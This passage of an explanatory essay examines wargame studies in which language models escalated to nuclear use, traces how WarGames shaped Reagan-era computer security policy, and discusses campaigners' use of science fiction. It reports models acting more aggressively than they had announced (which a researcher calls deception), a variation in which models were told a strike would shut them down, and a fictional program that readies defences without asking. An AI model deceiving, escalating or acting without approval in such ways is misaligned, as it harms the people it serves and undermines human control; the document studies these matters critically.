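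The other models wrote about nuclear weapons more as a means to an end. Gemini threatened to attack cities and declared that "we either win together or perish together." It also described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. Claude argued that if it backed down, every rival would learn that pressure worked. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but when the stakes were higher, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

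Payne calls this deception, and perhaps it is, but according to an appendix, each side saw the other's announcement only on the following turn, when it could also see the other's actual move. An announcement could therefore build or damage a side's reputation, but it could hardly mislead the other side about the move it described.

### What the instructions and the rules encouraged

A model in a game like this responds to the designer's instructions, and Payne's were often alarming. Gemini made its deliberate all-out attack in a scenario where Payne told both players that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Claude once justified a threat against cities by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'". Payne counts such reasoning as support for the theory that rising powers act before their chance disappears,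 but the model was partly repeating its instructions.

Payne replies that models need a recognisable setting to apply what they know, and that each model played both countries without its behaviour changing much. He mainly argues that the three models behaved very differently after reading the same scenarios, so the Cold War setting cannot have determined the outcome. These differences show that the choice of model matters, but the setting may still have had an effect, since the same instructions could have pushed all three towards escalation from different starting points. Payne also says that Cold War cues should have produced careful crisis management, yet elsewhere he suggests that the models may have picked up their casual attitude to tactical weapons from Cold War strategists.

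The games with deadlines were also mostly the ones with the most frightening stories, so GPT-5.2 might have been reacting to the stories rather than the deadlines. Payne acknowledges he can't fully separate the two. One scenario that supports his case was a race for mineral rights, with a 15-turn limit but no threat to either country's survival. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in it, and won both times.

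Rivera and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly by rerunning the neutral scenario with seven changes to the game or its instructions. None significantly changed any model's average escalation score, but GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent or nuclear actions when the researchers removed the countries' goals, some of which conflicted. Payne ran all his games in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asks whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, could make a model more restrained.

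The scoring in Payne's game also rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory moved to the side that had chosen the higher level of escalation, in proportion to the gap. A threat against cities counted in full only after a player had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their numerical values, though they could follow the balance of territory and notice what changed it. Refusing to make concessions may therefore have been good play, but it was not the only option. GPT-5.2 held back under the same rules in the open-ended games and lost. Payne suspects that training with human feedback made it reluctant to escalate until defeat was otherwise certain, though he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI.

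Payne accepts that most of these patterns are based on only a few cases, since there were just 21 games. He also expected newer versions, which might behave differently, to replace the models soon. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of situations, including arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation. This seems sensible, because a model has few chances to show restraint in a crisis game that somebody has to win.

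### No stakes and no launch authority

People take risks in games that they would not take with real cities. Rivera and colleagues tried to address this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences. In one variation they told the models that it was all a simulation, and the average scores did not change significantly. This may mean that the models would behave the same way if the stakes were real, or it may equally mean that a sentence about stakes has little effect on a language model. Tong Zhao of Princeton University leans towards the second explanation. He suggests in Jacobs's report for the technology site TechSpot, *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, that models may not understand stakes as people do.

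Neither experiment included people playing the same game, though that comparison would help. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found that the models were significantly more aggressive. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* quotes a weaker claim from them, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend on the scenario. Payne also suggests that people may be less restrained than we think. Governments have faced only a few serious nuclear crises, and all happened to end without nuclear use.

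No public evidence shows that any government has given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne says nobody is proposing it. He defends the research by arguing that armed forces already use AI to support decisions, and that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another. Rivera and colleagues expected models to start as advisers, whose advice people would come to follow with little thought. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Schneider said she had heard senior commanders ask for an AI that would draw on war games to tell them what to do in a crisis.

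The same article includes a possible counterexample. The company Rhombus Power claims that it helped India calm its 2025 conflict with Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear preparations. The company benefits from telling this story, but recognising harmless activity is very different from playing a president in a game that rewards escalation. A model that does badly in the game could still be useful for recognising harmless activity.

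### Why the results do not settle the argument of the film

WOPR stops because it has played out every nuclear war and found no winner. The language models in these experiments did not learn this way, because their developers had finished training them before the games began. A model could read about earlier turns, but it carried nothing over to the next game. Payne's three games of a model against itself were single matches, not repeated play like WOPR's. The GPT-5.2 match comes closest to the film's ending, with 40 turns and no nuclear strike, but one side slowly lost territory throughout.

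Payne's rules also left out the discovery that leads WOPR to call off its attack, that nobody can win a nuclear war. Mutual destruction counted only if both sides chose an all-out attack on the same turn, which never happened, so every game had a winner, even when a side launched everything. A program that learned by playing this game thousands of times might well learn to strike first, a strategy that fits the rules but would be terrible in a real nuclear war.

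Language models learn from what people have written, including strategy, history and fiction. Neither experiment measured how much the fiction affected the models' behaviour. The *Star Wars* passage shows that a model can reproduce a film's text, but not that films make models aggressive. Peaceful behaviour would be just as hard to interpret, because people have been quoting and summarising *WarGames* since 1983. If a model refused to fight because nobody can win, the refusal could come from reasoning about the crisis or from repeating the film.

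In one variation, Rivera and colleagues told the models that a nuclear strike on their country would shut them down permanently, which inadvertently tested something closer to Skynet's motive. Models trying to survive might have become noticeably more aggressive or more cautious, but average escalation scores did not change significantly. This is weak evidence against such a motive, because there were only ten runs per model and the threat existed only in the prompt.

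### How the news reports used the films

Reports on both experiments mentioned the films, usually to explain why readers should worry. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* compares Schneider's games with *The Terminator*, *WarGames* and *Dr. Strangelove*, and says that computers take over launch decisions from people in all three. That description doesn't fit *Dr. Strangelove* well, since a general starts the war in that film. The article also says that almost all the models fired indiscriminately and turned crises into wars, which is hard to reconcile with the results for GPT-4 and Claude 2.0.

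Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports Payne's numbers more carefully and explains that GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were accidents. It ends with the plot of *WarGames* and the hope that military AI will learn the same lesson in time. That hope assumes a machine could learn the lesson from experience, which Payne's games did not test. Jacobs doesn't mention the films but makes a more serious mistake. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and Jacobs presents them as the models choosing to escalate further than their own reasoning supported, but Payne's program imposed them at random.

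Payne encouraged the comparison himself. He announced the study in a post called *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a title that echoes WOPR's best-known line, and added that his simulation was "a WOPR". Reporters may have taken the idea from him, but the comparison had already appeared two years earlier in an article on Rivera and colleagues' experiment. *'We have it! Let's use it' proclaims the most warlike GPT-4-Base* opened with a game called "Global Thermonuclear Warfare", a slight misquotation of the name in the film.

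## How WarGames reached Reagan and changed computer security policy

*WarGames* had its clearest effect on government in computer security. Within days of the film's release, President Reagan reportedly asked his top general whether its plot could happen. Fifteen months later he signed a directive that gave wide powers over computer security to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Declassified papers support parts of the often-told story that the film led to the directive, but they also show that officials had their own reasons for writing it.

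### From Camp David to the Cabinet Room

Reagan saw the film so early because Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, knew the Reagans, who used to come to dinner at his parents' house when he was a boy. Lasker told MEL Magazine that shortly before the release he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway and signalled that he would call her. He arranged the screening through her office the next day.

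The Reagans and some of their staff watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was there, recalls that nobody spoke at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether that could really happen. The president's doctor said that it could, and that he had done it himself. He meant the scene in which David uses the ring-pull from a drinks can to make a payphone work.

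The journalist Fred Kaplan popularized the next part of the story in his book *Dark Territory*, and he also tells it in a WRVO radio interview, *'Dark Territory' Examines The Long History Of Cyber War* (2016). On the following Wednesday, 8 June, Reagan was at a White House meeting about something else when he began summarizing the film's plot in detail, while people around him raised their eyebrows and tried not to smirk. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey promised to look into it and came back a week later with his answer: "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

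The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *06/08/1983 (Case File: 150708)* (1983), a folder of the president's briefing papers, shows that a suitable meeting took place that day. At ten in the morning, Reagan was due to tell congressional leaders about an economic summit and preview his new position in the arms talks with the Soviet Union. Vessey is on the list of participants, and a memo from the same day names 16 members of Congress who came. One was Senator John Stennis, who had asked for an investigation of NORAD's false alerts three years earlier, so at least one person in the room had reason to take the question seriously. The papers list the agenda and the participants but don't record what was said.

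An older account, in the Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), differs from Kaplan's. In it, Reagan retold the plot two days after seeing the film. His audience was several Democratic congressmen who had supported the MX, a new nuclear missile, in return for a promise to pursue arms control. He began by reading from cue cards, then put them aside and asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*. He told them that he didn't understand computers very well but that the boy in the film obviously did, and "had tied into NORAD!" The question to Vessey does not appear in this account. Both versions probably describe the Wednesday meeting, and the older one probably has the day wrong, since the official schedule fits Kaplan's better. But Reagan often brought films into discussions, and he may have told this plot twice.

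The viewing and the retelling are therefore well supported, since there was a witness to the viewing and there is more than one account of the retelling. Unfortunately, the exchange with Vessey, which connects the film to the policy, depends on Kaplan's account.

Kaplan gives a believable account of where the answer came from. According to the extracts in MEL Magazine, Vessey's staff sent the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defence responsible for command, control, communications and intelligence. Latham, who had worked at the NSA, soon sent back the reply that Vessey gave the president. Nobody could have examined the military's computers properly in a week, so Latham was presumably passing on what he already believed.

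### What Reagan ordered

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984. Its premise was that computers and telecommunications were merging, and that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals could intercept or break into both. Officials were to concentrate first on computers connected to telecommunications lines. In *WarGames*, David reaches WOPR through such a connection.

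The directive required agencies to use whatever means necessary to secure any system that handled classified information. They had to protect sensitive but unclassified information in proportion to the threat and the damage its loss could cause. The government would also encourage, advise and, where appropriate, help private companies to protect systems that held information important to national security.

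Reagan also set up a steering group of senior officials, chaired by his national security adviser, to oversee the policy, and a committee with representatives from about 20 offices to work out the details. The defence secretary would put the resulting policies into effect as "executive agent", with the NSA's director under him as "national manager". The director could examine government systems for weaknesses, though he needed a department's permission to enter its facilities. He would also review and approve all standards, techniques and equipment used to secure government computers and communications.

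The directive made the assistant secretary of defence for command, control, communications and intelligence the committee's chairman. Latham held that post and, according to Kaplan, was also in charge of drafting the directive. So the official who told the president that the problem was worse than he thought then helped to design the solution and gave his own office a leading part in it. He was not a disinterested expert, though his warning may have been accurate.

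### Who objected to the NSA's role

Other agencies began to complain a year before Reagan signed. The CIA (1984), in a confidential paper of 7 February, went through a draft clause by clause. Until then the NSA had been one of ten equal members of a national committee on communications security. The CIA expected that its director would now have "a predominant role" in deciding how the whole government used computers. Some of its other objections were to matters that the final text handles differently:

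| What the CIA objected to in the draft | What the signed directive provides |
|---|---|
| The steering group would approve agencies' security budgets | The group reviews the budgets and makes recommendations, and the normal budget process continues |
| Agencies might lose the right to buy their own computers and word processors | The directive creates no new review of computer purchases |
| A military agency would help to protect private systems, which raised legal questions for the attorney general | The government encourages, advises and sometimes assists companies, and the attorney general sits on the steering group |
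| Everyone would have to use standards approved by the NSA | The NSA's director still approves security standards, but the steering group approves those that the Commerce Department issues |

Other departments may have pressed for the same changes, so the CIA may not deserve the credit. The NSA's director kept most of his new powers in any case.

The CIA was protecting its own responsibilities, but Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had a broader objection. The NSA's work was supposed to be directed at foreigners, and he did not want it involved in the daily lives of Americans. This worry grew when the administration applied the directive to ordinary information. The Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) dealt with federal computers that held no secrets in the formal sense. (MEL Magazine writes that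 privacy concerns prevented the new committee from ever forming. That is hard to believe of an organisation that was issuing numbered policies two years later.)

GAO, the congressional auditor, called the directive a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). When Brooks and his allies proposed a law on the same subject, GAO pointed out in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's purpose. The main disagreement was about who should be in charge. Congress passed the law, and from January 1988 a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, set the standards for unclassified federal computers, with the NSA as an adviser. This ended the most disputed part of the policy that people credit to *WarGames*, a little over three years after it began.

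### What was already under way

Willis Ware, who advised the screenwriters, had been warning about break-ins over shared networks since 1967. He then chaired a Defense Department task force, which reported in 1970 that existing technology could not reliably prevent them.

The department was working on computer security before WarGames. It had commissioned Ware's report, and in the 1970s the Air Force paid specialists to break into military systems and describe how they had done it. In 1981 the department set up a computer security centre at the NSA, which published its criteria for judging whether a computer was secure in August 1983, much too soon after the film for the film to have been the reason. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer who has written about the film's influence, told MEL Magazine that the department ignored Ware for years, until his warning came back to it through a Hollywood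 film and the president. That is a little unfair given this earlier work, but the work was technical and run by specialists, and none of it had made computer security a subject for the president.

Ware's influence is also hard to separate from the film's, because part of what made the film convincing came from him. If the film did influence Reagan, so did Ware's warning. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "the WarGames effect" for cases in which scientific advisers help to frighten the public into supporting a cause. Ware fits this description only loosely, because Lasker sought him out at RAND.

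The White House was already replacing the telecommunications directives inherited from President Carter. On 13 June 1983, nine days after the screening, Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive-97 (NSDD-97), National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983). The directive was meant to keep communications working during and after a nuclear war, and it set up a steering group under the national security adviser, much as NSDD-145 would do. Officials can hardly have prepared it in the five days after Reagan told his advisers about the film, and by Kaplan's chronology, Vessey had not yet returned with his answer when Reagan signed it.

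NSDD-97 left in force a second Carter directive, PD/NSC-24 of 1977, on protecting telecommunications from interception. NSDD-145 grew out of the effort to revise that directive. The best evidence is the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft with a covering note that a CIA official wrote to the agency's deputy director on 7 September. According to the note, Ken deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to revise PD/NSC-24. The group first met on 29 August and worked from an NSA draft. The official doesn't mention the film or a question from the president. He wrote because the White House had issued NSDD-97 without properly consulting the departments, and he wanted to avoid a repeat.

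The CIA official was also concerned that the draft now covered computers as well as telecommunications, which he called a significant change of scope. The film could have made the most difference here. The revision of PD/NSC-24 can be explained without it, but the decision to extend the policy to computers came within three months of Reagan's question, which was about computers. However, the NSA wrote the draft and had been running a computer security centre for two years, so it already had reason to include computers. Another possible influence appeared in August, when newspapers reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into computers around the country.

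Kaplan writes that Reagan's question led to memos, studies and meetings that culminated in NSDD-145. A memo from that June or July passing on the president's question and asking for a new directive would strongly support his account. Without one, it seems most likely that the film brought the subject to Reagan's attention, while Latham and the NSA supplied most of the directive's content. Some replacement for PD/NSC-24 would probably have come anyway, though it might have come later or included less about computers.

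Kaplan also calls NSDD-145 the first presidential directive on computer security. This is fair as a claim about presidential directives, but the budget office had already issued rules on the security of federal computers in 1978. Reagan's directive required the office to review those rules and amend them where necessary.

### The 414s and the computer crime laws

The film's role is easier to show in Congress, where a House subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman, a Democrat from Kansas, opened its hearings on computer security on 26 September 1983 with a few minutes of *WarGames*. (Petrov had dismissed his false alarm less than a day earlier, though nobody in Washington knew that.) One of the witnesses was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old from Milwaukee.

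Patrick belonged to the 414s, a group named after Milwaukee's telephone area code. They had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and another at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, often by trying passwords that the owners had never changed. They had started before the film opened, so it cannot have given them the idea, but reporters used it as a quick way to describe them. The 414s also made the film look more realistic, because a real teenager had used his home computer to get into a nuclear laboratory's systems, although not its secret ones.

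In 2008, eight years before Kaplan's book, the communications scholar Stephanie Schulte wrote a study of the film and computer policy that offers a reason why a film could matter so much. *Meryl Alper on Citations and Elision* (ckunzelman, 2016) quotes a passage from it in which she points out that Americans were buying home computers quickly but not modems, which connect a computer to a telephone line. Most of them therefore learned about the internet from the news and popular culture, such as *WarGames*, before they had used it. The same was presumably true of members of Congress. This helps explain why Glickman showed a clip instead of a diagram, but not whether the clip changed anyone's vote.

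In October 1984 Congress passed the first federal law aimed specifically at breaking into computers, as part of a much larger crime bill. The law made it an offence to obtain defence secrets or people's financial records by entering a computer without permission, or to interfere with a government machine. In its report on the bill, the House Judiciary Committee said WarGames realistically showed how a personal computer could dial numbers automatically and gain access to other machines. The committee was praising only the first half of the plot, and did not suggest that a computer might take over the missiles.

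Senator Abraham Ribicoff had already introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977. Florida passed its own law in 1978, and other states followed. The case of the 414s was probably a better argument for a federal law than the film was, because prosecutors struggled to find a suitable charge against them. Two members of the group eventually pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls.

Congress expanded the law in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which added offences such as computer fraud, causing damage and trading in stolen passwords. By then Congress had real cases to cite, and the Senate Judiciary Committee justified protecting medical records by describing how the 414s had reached cancer patients' radiation treatment records. The act is still the main federal law against hacking.

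New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) traces both the computer crime law and the changes at the Defense Department to Reagan's question. The link to the law is doubtful. Glickman was not among the 16 members of Congress who came to the Cabinet Room on 8 June, and he could have heard of the film without Reagan because it was showing widely in cinemas. His subcommittee's work may also have contributed to the directive. It published a report on computer security in April 1984, five months before Reagan signed NSDD-145, and GAO later judged the directive to be broadly in line with the report's recommendations.

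### A question about break-ins

*WarGames* depicts two separate dangers: a stranger getting into a military computer, and the military giving that computer control of its missiles. The government's known responses after Reagan saw the film all concern the first.

Reagan may have been asking about both break-ins and malfunctions. As Kaplan tells it in the radio interview, Reagan asked only whether "something like this" could happen, which could refer to any part of the plot. New America quotes a fuller version from Kaplan's book, in which Reagan also asks whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers. According to Weinberg, Nancy Reagan had been asking at Camp David about a computer malfunction that nearly leads to nuclear disaster. If her husband shared that worry, it may not have reached Latham, whose background was in communications security.

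Vessey's answer makes sense only if it was about break-ins. If he had looked into whether a computer could launch the missiles, he would have reported that it couldn't. When ABC News asked in 1983 whether the film's story could come true, a NORAD general replied that people, not computers, made the decisions there. So the military accepted in private that the film had a point about security, but publicly denied that it had one about automation. The military was largely right about automation, at least in the launch procedure.

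None of this was hostility towards the film. Lasker and Parkes had got their tour of NORAD through Lieutenant Colonel Duncan Wilmore, who ran the Air Force's public information office.

The released text of NSDD-145 gives no instructions about launching missiles or about keeping people in control of them. Paragraph 12 is missing from the released version, but it very likely concerns foreign governments buying or renting property from which they could threaten American communications. Paragraph 12 covers that subject in an undated draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, and the CIA had complained about a provision on it in February 1984.

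NSDD-97 deals with the command of nuclear forces. Its purpose was to keep the president in contact with them after an attack, and it set no rule about which decisions computers could make. It also came too early to be a response to the film.

David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for David Lightman, told MEL Magazine that enough weapons systems were connected before *WarGames* for somebody to hack them. He said that after Reagan saw the film, both superpowers took their systems offline and put more humans in the loop. He gives no evidence for this, and it is unclear where the additional people would have gone, since American missile crews were already in the loop in 1983.

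The film may have affected Reagan's view of nuclear weapons more generally. Weinberg says it reinforced Reagan's commitment to removing the nuclear threat, but that Reagan had formed his opinions long before and watched films for enjoyment. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2018) makes the same distinction between reinforcing his thinking and changing it. Weinberg, a loyal former aide, has an obvious reason to deny that films guided the president. However, the dates support him on one important point, because Reagan had announced his plan for a defence against nuclear missiles in March 1983, more than two months before he saw *WarGames*. On the morning of 8 June, just before he met the congressional leaders, he had an appointment with a senator to discuss the plan.

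The launch procedure did not include a computer, so *WarGames* could not have persuaded the government to remove one. The film could still have made officials more reluctant to add one. Showing that would require finding a proposal for automated launch that officials rejected partly because of the film, and no such proposal from the Reagan years is known.

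## How campaigners and journalists use the stories

When Reagan brought up *WarGames* in June 1983, he had to explain the plot to his visitors because the film had been in cinemas for less than a week. Journalists who write about military AI can now rely on readers to know such plots. In May 2014 governments met in Geneva for the first United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. The *Wall Street Journal* headlined its report "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". The headline doesn't mention Skynet or nuclear war, but readers who have seen *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* will think of both.

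A reference like this saves space and lets the writer imply a judgement without arguing for it, because readers remember how badly things went in the film. But the film's details may not fit the subject. The talks in Geneva were about weapons that pick targets on a battlefield, whereas on Judgment Day a defence computer launches nuclear missiles. Other reports made the same connection. The Taipei Times (2014) opened its story with "Armies of Terminator-like warriors", Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*, and a few outlets chose Cylons, the hostile robots of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*.

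The pictures that accompany articles about military AI can mislead more than the headlines. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) describes stock images, often used with these articles, of white or metallic humanoid robots marching in formation, holding guns or pressing nuclear buttons. The fictional computers WOPR, Colossus and Skynet never press a button, because people have wired the missiles to them. Editors presumably use humanoids because they need an illustration, and decision-support software looks like any other program on an office screen.

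### Who brings in the science fiction

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations led by Human Rights Watch, began in April 2013 and wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Critics soon accused it of using Hollywood to frighten people. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, answered them in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article for the political science site Good Authority. She argued that the press and the campaign's opponents brought up science fiction much more than the campaigners did. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and observed them at key events.

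Part of her evidence is the order of events. Reporters were comparing real weapons with *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* by 2007, six years before the campaign existed. Scientists were raising the alarm at about the same time, but for reasons unrelated to rebellious machines. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, said in 2008 that he could see no way for an autonomous robot to tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. In 2009 he and others founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which asked disarmament groups for help. The groups refused because they feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears.

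This refusal is probably the most concrete effect of the stories on the campaign. The films seem to have delayed an organised movement against autonomous weapons, which is the opposite of the effect the critics had in mind. Carpenter doesn't claim that the films caused the whole six-year gap, and the groups may have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of money or a lack of actual weapons to point to. But by her account, the groups rejected a specific proposal because it resembled fiction.

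When the groups took up the issue, they adopted the name that reporters were likely to use anyway. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, explained the choice with a line from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". He advised mentioning science fiction once and then moving on to the real world. Carpenter thought the name influenced press coverage of the campaign, but she found no sign that it made the public more afraid.

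Apart from the name, the campaigners mostly kept their distance from the films. Their logo combined gears with a crosshair, and their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. They spoke of "killer robots" to the public and of "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" to governments. Carpenter, who attended the 2014 Geneva talks, reports that no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* when arguing on the floor. Nils Melzer, an expert from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, did show a picture from *Terminator 2*, and then promised to be objective and not to demonise the weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thinks such weapons could be more humane than soldiers, accused the coalition of "hype".

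Carpenter's observations of what people said at the conference are strong evidence because she was there. What campaigners told her about their motives is weaker evidence, since they had good reason to present themselves as sober. Two titles in her bibliography also show that the campaign did not always avoid films. In February 2014, with a remake of *RoboCop* in cinemas, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on its website. On 7 May, less than a week before the Geneva talks, Human Rights Watch published Wareham's article "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". However, Wareham also said that the campaign's first press release had made clear that it was not talking about the Terminator. Carpenter's claim therefore holds well for the campaign's arguments to governments, but less well for its publicity.

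It can also be hard to decide who counts as part of the campaign. In January 2013 the blog Lawfare published a satirical *Terminator* video by Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, as part of a debate about whether international law should forbid autonomous weapons. Carpenter's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) accurately treats the video as Malinowski's private work, but a critic of the campaign could reasonably have seen it as the campaign's.

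In that post Carpenter considered how to classify such uses of fiction, starting from a list by the political scientists Daniel Nexon and Iver Neumann. A story may *determine* a policy when officials know too little about a problem to frame it in any other way. It may *inform* people by giving them general knowledge that they bring to an issue, *enable* a policy by supplying a persuasive metaphor, or *naturalise* an idea by making it familiar before anyone proposes it. Carpenter doubted that researchers could tell the last three apart in practice. She suggested that an enabling effect would require evidence that the metaphor had influenced an audience, which the video alone could not provide. She also proposed another effect, in which a joke about robots eases a bitter argument and reminds the opponents that they are all fans of the same films.

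Carpenter relied on examples, interviews and observation, so she could not say how much more often the press used science fiction than the campaign did. Researchers could measure the difference by counting. For *Contending Frames*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched 7.9 million American news articles from 2012 to 2020 for several ways of presenting AI, including one they labelled "Killer Robots". Such a count can show how common a theme is, but somebody would still have to read the articles to find out whether a reporter, a headline writer or a campaigner had introduced it.

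More recent research on news coverage is mostly about other topics. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, describes coverage that still promotes technical progress but increasingly mentions inequality, surveillance and bias. It also cites a 2024 study which found that Chinese state-aligned media stressed national pride and almost never mentioned risks. *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (2026) examines 308 articles from newspapers in 19 countries about faked videos in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Horvathova, in a dissertation at the London School of Economics, did look for science fiction in British news about AI as a threat to humanity. She analysed the language of selected articles, which can show how a comparison works but not how often journalists make one. No known study from 2025 or 2026 has counted film references in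 reports on military AI, so the evidence that they are common still consists of examples, such as the coverage of the AI crisis games.

### A film made to persuade

Some campaigners write their own fiction. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons, released the short film *Artificial Escalation* on 17 July 2023. It is set in 2032, after the United States and China have both built AI into their nuclear command systems. The institute published a minute-by-minute backstory for the film that explains the war in much more detail.

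In the backstory, a fictional company sells the American military a decision-support program called TLDR. Its makers train it on simulations until its advice closely matches that of human experts, and it performs well in several minor incidents. China has a similar program. Then a Chinese drone malfunctions during an exercise and strays into Taiwanese airspace:

1. Taiwan's commanders shoot the drone down, choosing from options that TLDR has given them.
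2. China responds with what it intends as a very limited cyberattack. Its AI hacking program goes further than anyone expected and gets into the American nuclear command system by way of a fax machine in Nebraska.
3. An operator at NORAD accepts TLDR's urgent request for a higher alert. TLDR then readies the missile defences without asking, because it needs no approval for merely raising alert levels.
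4. The Chinese system takes this as the opening move of an American first strike and starts to move China's missiles, which alarms the American system in turn. TLDR recommends going to DEFCON 2, and the officers accept the advice as if it were an order.
5. On advice from their own program, Chinese officers send underwater drones closer to American submarines. One drone blows itself up to avoid capture and sinks the USS *Nebraska*.
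6. The president approves a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese warheads. Taiwan fires 34 cruise missiles, which carry ordinary explosives but could have been nuclear.
7. China concludes that a first strike is under way and launches. The United States launches in return, and nearly eight billion people eventually starve.

The events up to the launches take about an hour and a half. The institute states in the backstory that TLDR is not conscious or self-aware and has no wish to win, rule or survive. The plot depends on officers who accept a program's mistakes and on two systems that provoke each other although neither side wants a war, both of which the Hollywood films mostly leave out. In *Artificial Escalation* (2023), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark of the institute wrote that films usually show either a rogue AI or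 a person misusing one. They thought it more realistic that people would willingly hand over control while believing they still had it.

The backstory is less convincing as evidence that AI would cause such a war. Before the crisis, China gives up its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and the United States arms Taiwan with missiles that might be nuclear and refuses to let anybody inspect them. The two governments have no reliable way to talk to each other, and a working hotline might have stopped the war at several points, even with TLDR in place. The president also approves the attack on China's warheads after a long and furious debate among his advisers, so at that point AI has not left people too little time to think.

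A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. If the war required eight independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, only one crisis in 256 would lead to it. These numbers are invented, and many other sequences could also end in war, so the calculation is a reason to doubt this particular story rather than the general danger. The institute cites sources for most of the steps, which help to show that each could happen but not that they would happen together.

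An earlier film from the institute, *Slaughterbots* (2017), met with a similar objection. In it, terrorists get hold of tiny drones that fly up to people's heads and explode. Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called the film "very much science fiction" in an op-ed excerpted on the center's website (CNAS 2017), and wrote that its slick production helped to hide gaps in its logic. In IEEE Spectrum's *Debating Slaughterbots*, he accepted that small-scale drone attacks were already happening but found mass killings by terrorists implausible, partly because such weapons are hard to obtain or smuggle outside war zones. Campaigners who present a story as something that could happen have to defend its plausibility, while the makers of a film like *The Terminator* do not.

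Tegmark told TIME, in *Max Tegmark*, that the Future of Life Institute had made *Artificial Escalation* to illustrate how AI could drive escalation faster than people could assess or calm it. On its page for the film, the institute asks viewers to read about the risks and possible policies and to share the film. It also calls on governments to prohibit some uses of AI in nuclear command, though the film can't show which uses those should be.

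The film got some attention in the press, including the article in the Bulletin and the interview in TIME. Dazed's *AI chatbots are worryingly enthusiastic about nuclear war*, a report on the crisis games, also directed readers to a video by the institute, apparently this film. The institute announced the film in *Hollywood Talks AI*, a newsletter with more than 29,000 subscribers, though that is not the number who watched it. The same issue made use of the kind of rogue machine that the institute had carefully kept out of its own film. It recommended the new *Mission: Impossible* film as a "relevant cautionary tale", while admitting that its villain does not resemble current AI.

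There is no known evidence that *Artificial Escalation* changed a policy or even its viewers' opinions. The institute released it the day before the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, where Secretary-General António Guterres said that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. He would surely have said this without the film. The institute also pays for more conventional work, such as the February 2025 expert meeting that led to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). If officials adopted the institute's ideas, it would be hard to tell whether they got them from the film or from the experts.

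Campaigners still hope to reach a mass audience. On a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris promoted a documentary called *The AI Doc* by recalling *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that more than 100 million people watched on one night in 1983. A short film on the internet faces far more competition for viewers than that broadcast did, and many of the people who watch it may already agree with it.

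### Do the stories mislead or warn?

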